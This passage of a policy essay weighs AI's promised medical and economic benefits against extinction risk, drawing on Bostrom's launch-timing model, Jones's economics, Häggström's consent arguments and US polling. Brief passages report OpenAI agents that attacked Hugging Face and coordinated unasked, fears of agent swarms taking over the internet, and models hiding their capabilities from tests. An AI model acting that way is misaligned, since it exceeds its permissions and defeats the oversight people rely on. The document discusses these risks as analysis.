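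Amodei also argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology, and that better researchers could make ten times as many. His best example is CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that scientists now use to edit genes. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see what it could do. More intelligence might well have shortened that delay. But the first approved treatment, which Leiden's company sells, came 11 years after scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. A similar wait could push treatments based on the next such discovery past Amodei's date, even if AI made the discovery tomorrow.

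The critics are probably right about the date, but they have not shown that AI will make little difference to medicine. Several expect it to help a great deal.

### What exists so far

The strongest evidence of a medical benefit comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI found 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance, and the trial has not shown that fewer women die.

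AI has improved hurricane forecasts. Google DeepMind's weather model predicts a storm three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The extra day gives people more time to leave. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use the model but still make the official forecast themselves.

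The most advanced example in drug design is probably zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. Chemists at Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger found it using both physics simulations and machine learning, so it is only partly an AI drug. The Japanese company Takeda bought it for $4 billion. *Takeda’s zasocitinib shows high rates of skin clearance* (Everson, 2026) reports that it succeeded in the last stage of trials and that 64 million people have psoriasis. It also did better in a direct comparison than Sotyktu, an existing pill that acts on the same protein, according to *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026). The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (pharmaphorum, 2026).

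AI did more of the work on rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. Software from Insilico Medicine picked the protein to target and designed the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a 12-week trial with 71 patients. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. The result is promising but far from proof, because each of those groups had fewer than 20 people.

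The most capable general models have done their most impressive work in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 of its AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours (Live Science, 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). Results in biology are at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes new proteins that a general model designed to stick to particular targets. About 11 percent did so in laboratory tests. Specialized models helped supply and select the designs. Anthropic's Claude has found a molecular machine that may offer a new way to edit genes, according to Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. If it does, it would be the kind of discovery Amodei hoped AI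 would make.

Anthropic's own medical work is recent. It began its drug discovery program by July 2026, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026), and by October it was also working with six organizations that develop medicines. As Ramesh notes, the company acknowledges that most of this research has not reached human testing. The founders' letter cites a smaller benefit that already exists: Claude can cut the time it takes to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes." That would bring a drug to patients at most a few months sooner.

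### Which benefits need the most capable models?

A developer that offers these benefits as a reason to permit frontier AI should count only those that depend on it.

| Benefit | Kind of AI | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer screening | Specialized | Large randomized trial |
| Hurricane forecasts | Specialized | In use |
| Zasocitinib | Specialized | FDA review |
| Rentosertib | Specialized | Small trial in patients |
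| Protein design | General, with specialized help | Laboratory tests |
| Possible gene-editing mechanism | General | Early research |
| Navier–Stokes solution | General | Computer-checked proof |

The systems in the first four rows can't take over the internet or build their own successors. A government could stop companies from training more capable general models and still keep all the benefits of those systems, much as the United States kept DDT for disease control after banning it on cotton. The table is a little unfair to general models, since the best ones are new and medical trials take years.

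Amodei replies that he has in mind a "virtual biologist" that chooses the experiments, directs the people or robots who run them, and invents new methods. He thinks the most common misunderstanding of his view is that AI will only analyze data for biologists. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, performs one step of research very well. Hassabis himself says that researchers still have to establish whether a compound works and whether it is safe. Even a separate tool for every step might never do all that a scientist does. The protein results give this view some support, because a general model did work that people usually leave to specialized ones.

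Even if curing most diseases requires general AI, companies may not need to build it as fast as they can. An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a set of cures would save five million lives a year, and scientists without AI would find them in 2076. The fastest possible AI development would bring them in 2036, and slower, more careful development would bring them in 2040.

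| Compared with | Years gained by the fastest development | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 200 million |
| Slower AI | 4 | 20 million |

A developer could truthfully say that its technology would save 200 million lives when only 20 million of them depend on developing it quickly. Twenty million is still an enormous number, and anyone who favors slower development has to explain what the delay would achieve.

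The medical critics don't discuss what their objection implies about slowing AI development. If trials and biology limit how quickly cures arrive, the promised cures will not arrive by 2036, but slowing AI by four years would also delay them by less than four years, because some of that time would have been spent waiting for trials anyway. If Amodei is right that a shortage of intelligence is the main obstacle, the promise is more credible, and more people would die because of a delay. A developer can't consistently blame slow trials when a cure is late and also claim that every month of AI progress counts when someone proposes a pause.

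A pause on building stronger models would also leave the existing ones in use. Scientists have had little time to apply the models of 2026 to medicine, and they could continue that work for years.

### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei does not think people have to choose between stopping and racing. In November he objected to describing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The chance that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, he argued, depends on its developer's safeguards. The chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well people can see what it is doing, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He concludes that people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it.

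This is a good point, and it fits the history of asbestos, where dust control would have saved many lives without reducing fire protection. But by the same reasoning, the benefits of AI don't justify building it carelessly, and a developer has to show that its own methods are careful.

In September Amodei explained why he had come to favor a slower pace. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show both how to build AI well and what can go wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He was also newly worried because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together in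 ways nobody asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, while smaller-scale research continues. The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build better ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

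The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports these steps but considers them far too small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait as AI progress accelerated, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later and nearly all office work about four weeks later. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the takeover of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

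The group wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland says making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make a superintelligent system safe. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when anyone in a country may develop AI above a given level of ability. The proposal focuses on reducing the risk to human survival.

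Anyone who also counts the patients has to estimate how many would die during a delay. In the invented example, five million people die for every year the cures are delayed. A ten-year slowdown that delayed the cures by ten years would lead to 50 million deaths, and a three-day delay would lead to about 41,000. These figures make almost any delay look terrible unless they are compared with an estimate of how many people the delay protects. Nick Bostrom has built a formal model of this trade-off. Amodei and Lifland both accept that some delay is justified, and they disagree mainly about how much researchers could improve safety with each extra year.

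## Accepting a chance of irreversible catastrophe for large benefits

How long a company should delay a dangerous product depends partly on whether anyone could correct a mistake afterwards. Phasing out leaded gasoline protected children born later, although it could not restore the intelligence that other children had already lost. No such correction would be possible if an AI system killed everyone.

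In *Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) describes two ways a step can be irreversible. It can take away choices people may later want, or destroy something unique. He finds these meanings more useful than the sense in which every loss is irreversible because time runs only one way. Extinction would be irreversible in both of the useful senses. Someone estimating the net benefit of an ordinary product can assume that people will withdraw it if it turns out badly, but they cannot assume this for a product that might cause extinction.

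### What waiting can teach

Economists have a standard way to value keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness when the value of preserving it is uncertain. A government can still build on preserved land later, but it cannot restore the wilderness after building. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

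A hypothetical product shows how large this value can be. The product has a 90 percent chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 100, and a 10 percent chance of being harmful. The harm is 20 if the company can withdraw the product after a year, but 800 if nobody can stop the harm. Waiting a year to launch reduces the benefit by 5 but reveals whether the product is safe.

| Kind of harm | Expected result of selling now | Expected result of waiting a year |
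|---|---|---|
| Stops when the company withdraws the product | (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 20) = 88 | 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 |
| Cannot be stopped | (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 800) = 10 | 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 |

In the bottom row, the company could truthfully claim an expected net benefit of 10, although waiting is worth more than eight times as much.

The argument works only if people learn something while they wait. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If the company learned nothing about the invented product during a year's wait, the expected result would fall from 10 to 5.5, and the company might as well sell the product now. Amodei similarly said that researchers would have learned little from a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak. The best reply is a limited trial, like a 1925 proposal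 to study leaded gasoline in a few garages while public sales stopped. But a very capable AI system would be much harder to contain than gasoline in a few garages.

### Precautions against the worst case

Sunstein (2006) turns this reasoning into advice for regulators in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. He argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay something to keep the option of preventing it later. When the worst outcome would be a catastrophe, he thinks they should take special precautions against it.

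*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for taking special precautions against catastrophic risks. First, people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a small chance of an enormous harm. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing eight billion people, for example, is eight million expected deaths. Second, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Third, sometimes nobody knows the probabilities, so the expected loss can't be calculated reliably. This last reason applies strongly to AI. The expert estimates listed in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster anywhere from below 0.01 percent to above 95 percent.

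The main objection is that caution has risks of its own. Sunstein had made it himself a year earlier in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which attacks the broader idea that regulators should act against any potential harm, even one that may never happen. He calls that idea incoherent because every option carries risks, including precaution. A rule against risking any deaths would stop a company from releasing an AI system that might kill people, but it would also stop a government from delaying one that might cure them. Sunstein's narrower principles avoid this contradiction, but they don't settle how much precaution to take.

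Caution can also cause irreversible harm, as the OECD notes. For example, patients may die during a delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to weigh the deaths that delaying AI would cause against the risk of catastrophe. It lists many ways a badly planned pause could increase the danger from AI. Research might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programs. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly once it ends.

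### Forty years or 1,400

Critics often compare building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to playing Russian roulette with everyone's life. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes drastically.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

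(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

If superintelligence extended the 40 years only to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

Doubts about the medicine lower the limit less than one might expect. Suppose a successful launch has a one in ten chance of bringing 1,400 years, and otherwise people still have 40. The average after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the limit is 77 percent. At one chance in a hundred, the limit is still about 25 percent. Even a small chance of 1,400 years greatly raises the average, so the result depends heavily on a figure for which nobody has direct evidence.

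Launching AI now looks best when the only alternative is never launching it. Bostrom therefore also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer.

### How long to wait

In this version, about 2.5 percent of people die each year before the launch, and the chance that a launch would be catastrophic falls by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die that year and would otherwise have survived the launch. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

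(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If it falls by 10 percent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the answer is 18.6 percent. Starting from 50 percent, the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. About a fifth of the people alive at the start would die in the meantime.

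Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. If they discount future years of life by 3 percent a year, 0.03 goes into the formula's denominator, and the best wait becomes 11.3 years. The table applies his formulas to several cases.

| Risk of catastrophe at the start | Yearly fall in that risk | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3 percent discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
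| 10% | 10% | None | None |
| 10% | 50% | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 10% | 14.9 years | 16.9 years |

Without discounting, both very fast and very slow safety progress favor an earlier launch, because fast progress soon makes AI safe enough and slow progress makes waiting nearly useless. Discounting favors a later launch because most of the 1,400 years are far away, whereas a catastrophe would take away years that are close. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, discounting also lowers the highest acceptable chance of catastrophe from 97 percent to about 44 percent, so the higher figure does not apply at ordinary economic discount rates.

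In Bostrom's more complicated models, people should usually launch sooner if life after the launch is much better as well as longer. They should wait longer if they value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after an advanced system exists, when researchers can test it directly. In many of these cases, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

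People would lose much less by waiting for superintelligence if medicine progressed without it. If they became confident that aging would soon slow by 90 percent, Bostrom says, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most of them would still be alive. Specialized AI might help slow aging, so if drugs designed with narrow tools succeed, that could be a reason to delay general AI. The best launch date also differs between people. Someone with two years to live gains nothing from a launch in nine years, while a healthy teenager has time to wait for a safer one.

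Bostrom counts only people alive now in his analysis and leaves future generations for later work. He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the launch date and attempts to change it could backfire.

### How much more wealth is worth

AI developers promise abundance as well as cures, and economists have studied how much risk greater wealth would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones imagines a society deciding how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use.

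How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, so that going from $80,000 a year to $160,000 is as good as going from $40,000 to $80,000. Then society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57 percent higher and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, society should not use the AI under either assumption.

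The tolerable risk falls so sharply because gains that keep halving add up to a finite total. Going from $40,000 to $80,000 is as good as all later increases put together. Jones assumes that Americans currently value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, or roughly $250,000. On these assumptions, even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than today, and few people would accept a large chance of dying for that.

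Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that society should accept for permanently faster growth. Growiec and Prettner make a similar calculation using 30 percent annual growth and a 3 percent discount rate.

| What each doubling of consumption adds, compared with the one before | Jones: 10% growth | Jones: 10% growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner: 30% growth |
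|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| About 70 percent as much | – | – | 0.28% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 26.5% | – |

The tiny figures in the last column fit the formulas only if people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive, which leaves almost no room for life to improve. With a more realistic multiple of 100, the same formulas would give about 6 percent instead of 0.28 percent, and about 0.5 percent instead of 0.001 percent. The tolerable risk would still fall steeply as extra consumption lost its value, but it would not come so close to zero.

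Halving the death rate makes a large risk acceptable again in Jones's model, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. Growiec and Prettner leave out the benefit of longer lives, whereas Bostrom's argument depends entirely on it. Extra wealth alone would justify only a small risk, unless people value it far more than most economists think, so a developer who wants to justify a substantial risk of extinction has to rely on the promise of cures.

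Someone who would accept a given risk should still pay to make it smaller. The values economists place on life imply that an American would give up about $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year to reduce the risk from AI is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even when future generations are given no weight.

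### Would people take the bet?

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), thinks most people would refuse a bet like Bostrom's. If someone asked them what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, he expects they would dismiss the question as crazy rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent.

Häggström's guess is plausible, though he doesn't cite a survey and people often accept a risk of dying in surgery. The guess raises a difficulty for the model, because someone who cared only about the length of her own life and refused even a 1 percent risk would have to think that 1,400 more years were hardly better than 40. A few people may think so, but most of those who refuse probably either doubt the promise or care about something the model leaves out.

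Bostrom acknowledges that people care about one another, but expects much of this concern to cancel out. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren want an earlier one for hers. Häggström replies that this covers only people alive now, and that he also cares about those who will come after. He accuses Bostrom of protecting himself with a disclaimer, since readers will remember the argument for speed while Bostrom can say he was only following one moral view to its conclusion. It is normal for a philosopher to work out what a single view implies, but the paper's surgery comparison is much easier to remember than its limits, and a developer could easily quote the comparison without them.

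Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, the subject of a paper Häggström published in 2025.

### People who are not yet born

The loss of future generations can outweigh the deaths of everyone alive today. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with eight billion people alive at a time and each living 80 years, about 100 trillion people would be born. A 1 percent chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of a trillion future lives, 125 times the present population.

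Counting these people makes the case for waiting much stronger. A ten-year delay would use up only a hundred-thousandth of the million years, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, by contrast, a fifth of the people counted would die during a ten-year delay.

Giving weight to future people does not always favor caution, however. Jones finds that if AI brings only wealth, the tolerable risk falls toward zero as society gives more weight to the future. If AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises above 90 percent in one of his examples, because every later generation would live longer too. But that example again compares using AI now with never using it. If a safer launch a few decades from now could give later generations the same long lives, they would have little reason to want the risky one.

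Many people doubt that future generations should count so heavily. Someone who is never born doesn't miss anything, and on some moral views preventing a birth harms nobody. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, object on practical grounds that a democracy can't base its policy on counting every possible future person fully, because governments would then have to reduce the risk of extinction even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes, which agrees with Jones's result.

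Giving even moderate weight to later generations could also justify a much longer wait before launch. In Bostrom's example, the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those who come later, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19.

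### When everyone would die together

Suppose one product will certainly kill a randomly chosen tenth of the world's population, and another has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. Under either product, each person has a 10 percent chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is about 800 million. Jones's model treats the two risks as equal, though he notes that many people feel they are different. Ex ante contractualists would also struggle to distinguish them, because they judge a risk by each person's own prospects.

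The two products do differ for anyone who cares about other people. In a family of four, the chances would be

| Outcome for the family | A tenth of people die | 10% chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| All four survive | 66% | 90% |
| At least one survives | 99.99% | 90% |

Someone who mainly dreads losing a relative might prefer the second product, which leaves no one to grieve. Someone who wants her children to outlive her, or wants anyone at all to carry on, would prefer the first. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for preferring the first. People can guard against their own deaths by having children, but that doesn't help if everyone dies at once. They cite research suggesting that evolution should make people more averse to a shared risk than to an equal risk that strikes individuals separately.

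But shared risk isn't always worse than scattered risk. Bostrom notes that his chance of catastrophe could also represent the share of people who die. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97 percent of humanity, about 7.8 billion people, would pass his first test if the remaining 240 million lived another 1,400 years. If nobody knew beforehand who would survive, everyone's life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Most people would surely call such a launch mass murder, and the survival of some people hardly makes it better. So a rise in everyone's life expectancy can't be enough to justify a launch, whether the deaths are shared or scattered.

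Deaths that are spread over time also give a warning. Merck could withdraw Vioxx while most of its users were still alive. A product that might kill everyone at once could have a perfect safety record right up to the catastrophe.

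## Consent and fairness when the whole public is exposed to AI risk

If an advanced AI system killed everyone, many of its victims would be people who had never used AI. Philosophers who think a risk can't be justified solely by adding up gains and losses would therefore look beyond a developer's forecast of benefits and ask whether the people exposed had agreed to the risk, or at least stood to gain from it.

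### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi ride with two close relatives. A bridge ahead is starting to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which OpenAI did in August 2025. A new model can do far more good than saving five minutes, but nobody knows the odds of disaster, and it puts eight billion people at risk without asking them first, as the driver did with his passengers.

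Häggström wouldn't object to a 10^−30 chance of ending civilization, since crossing a street probably carries a larger one. A one-in-a-million chance means 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that number seriously but won't call such a risk forbidden on that basis alone, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter," the highest chance of extinction they would accept for the sake of AI. His own is 2 percent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges, without a calculation, to be at least 10 percent. His main demand, that developers show the risk is small before they release a model, doesn't depend on that estimate. He thinks current tests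 can't show this, because no set of tests covers every situation a model will meet and a capable model may hide what it can do.

He also warns against applying a limit like 2 percent to each release separately. If every new model brought an independent 2 percent chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be

0.98^35 ≈ 49 percent.

To keep the total risk from all 35 at 2 percent, each could have a risk of only about 0.06 percent. The risks are probably not independent, since surviving several similar models is some evidence that the next one is safe. Even so, a limit on total risk has to cover all the companies together, and no developer can meet it alone.

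### Who would have to agree

Häggström thinks the informed consent that doctors ask of patients fits this case badly. Giving everyone a veto would bring back the paralysis problem. Hansson objects that without a veto, the word "consent" no longer applies, because people cannot opt out. In the 2025 paper, Häggström asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent," which would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he asks more specifically for the consent of a "solid majority of the world's population."

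If 60 percent of eight billion people accepted the risk from AI, 3.2 billion would still face a risk they had not accepted. Someone who thinks gains to some cannot offset harm to others will deny that a majority can waive the minority's claims. If a driver wants to jump a gap in a bridge, two passengers can't consent on behalf of the third. A vote is easier to defend as a fair way to decide when everyone must share the same outcome.

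In 2016, Sam Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* points out that OpenAI never did this, and calls building superintelligence without the public's permission a form of tyranny.

A few companies are now making a choice about AI that exposes the whole public to risk, whereas farming and the Industrial Revolution came about over generations through millions of separate choices. Nobody voted for those changes either, and collective consent to changes that large may never have been possible. Without holding a world referendum, a government could still choose 100 citizens at random, let them question experts for several months, and ask them how much risk they would accept. The citizens might mostly defer to the experts, as legislators often do.

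#### Governments

Elected governments already accept risks on behalf of their citizens when they build roads or license nuclear plants, which is a good answer to the demand for unanimity, at least for risks that stay within one country. But Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's population, and an AI catastrophe could also kill the other 96 percent. *The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to the democratic principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, which would limit what a government could permit even with its own voters' support.

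A government also has to decide for itself how much risk is tolerable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI technologists are setting that level without democratic deliberation. The Trump administration has since blocked some releases, but it hasn't specified its criteria, so voters can't tell how much risk it is accepting on their behalf.

Voters can later withdraw their consent to most risks. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes the consent of the governed as an ongoing process that includes the power to revoke it. A country can close a nuclear plant it regrets building, but nobody could revoke consent to a superintelligence that had escaped human control. That is a reason to require more than a bare majority before taking the risk, as many constitutions do for amendments.

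#### The sick

People who want faster progress can make the same complaint about consent against a pause. Patients whom a cure might have saved would die waiting for it, and nobody would have asked them. This is part of the appeal of Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery, since a dying patient may sensibly choose a dangerous operation.

A patient who agrees to surgery risks only her own life, and she can't accept a chance of death on her neighbor's behalf. Her objection to a pause in AI development is still serious, especially if a government forbids willing companies to develop what might save her. Going ahead and waiting both affect people who never agreed, so consent can't settle the matter without a fair way to decide, and patients should have a vote in that decision.

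### What Americans say

Opinion polls are the closest thing to such a vote so far, and the best recent ones cover only Americans. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys of randomly chosen people, including ones by Pew, Quinnipiac and Ipsos. He leaves out online panels that anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. All five found more negative views of AI than positive ones. The question closest to a net social benefit claim comes from a sixth survey, Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026).

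| Survey in 2026 | Adults | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | Does more AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% concerned, 9% excited, 37% in between |
| Quinnipiac, March | 1,397 | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% harm, 34% good |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% "extremely bad," 2% "extremely good" |
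| Verasight, May | 1,000 | Do you agree that "the benefits of AI outweigh the risks"? | 35% agree, 37% disagree, 27% neither |

Americans are about evenly divided on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, but they feel much more worried than excited, and opinion has become more negative. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* describes a poll that asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about its risks. People favored the statement about potential by about 52 percent to 33 in 2020, but by 2026 they favored the one about risks by 49 to 43.

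Many people also worry about extinction. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser concludes that most Americans believe the risk exists, which seems fair, but their concern doesn't mean they think extinction is likely. The question didn't mention a probability of extinction or a cure in exchange for accepting the risk, so the answers can't test Häggström's guess that most people would refuse Bostrom's bet.

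The polls are clearer about speed. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace about right and 8 percent thought it too slow. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, while 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it, and were optimistic about its scientific benefits. Truthdig's prediction that voters would end AI development altogether goes further than this evidence.

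These answers suggest that many people would accept AI on certain conditions. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. Outside evaluation of the most capable models is still largely voluntary.

It is less clear whom the public would trust to enforce those conditions. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 67 percent did not trust the government to regulate AI.

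The November 2026 midterms were a small step toward the kind of election Häggström wants. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, but mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). It would therefore be unfair to interpret the result as permission to risk a catastrophe.

### Do developers share the public's values?

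The lack of consent would matter less if developers wanted roughly what everyone else wants. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest essay published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, argues that many don't. It claims that a large share of AI developers lean toward total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being among all creatures that can feel. If AIs could be happy, and could produce more happiness than people from the same resources, that total might be highest in a universe without humans. A developer who believed this might accept a risk of extinction that most people would refuse.

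A strict total utilitarian has no basic reason to prefer humans, so the point about the theory is correct. The evidence about actual developers is much weaker. It includes a rough estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and another 5 percent because they think it would be fitter to survive. The essay also lists developers' links to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, including marriages and shared houses. These links don't show that the developers want to replace humanity, and AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

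Utilitarian reasoning can also support caution. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting, and an AI that escaped human control might not feel anything. Bostrom's argument for an early launch counts only people alive now, so it isn't total utilitarianism. The essay proposes that the government might one day block utilitarians' influence inside AI companies. This would punish people for their moral beliefs, which seems to conflict with the essay's concern for democracy.

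Häggström (2026), in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, makes a milder complaint that these replies do not answer, which is that a few thousand developers are putting eight billion people at risk. Those developers would be unrepresentative even if none of them were utilitarians.

### Those at risk and those responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

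Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard, because the people who can prevent the harm are not the ones who would suffer most from it. Asbestos companies were in much the same position relative to their workers. The moral hazard is weaker for extinction, since developers would die too, and stronger for fraud or mass unemployment, which wealthy developers could more easily escape.

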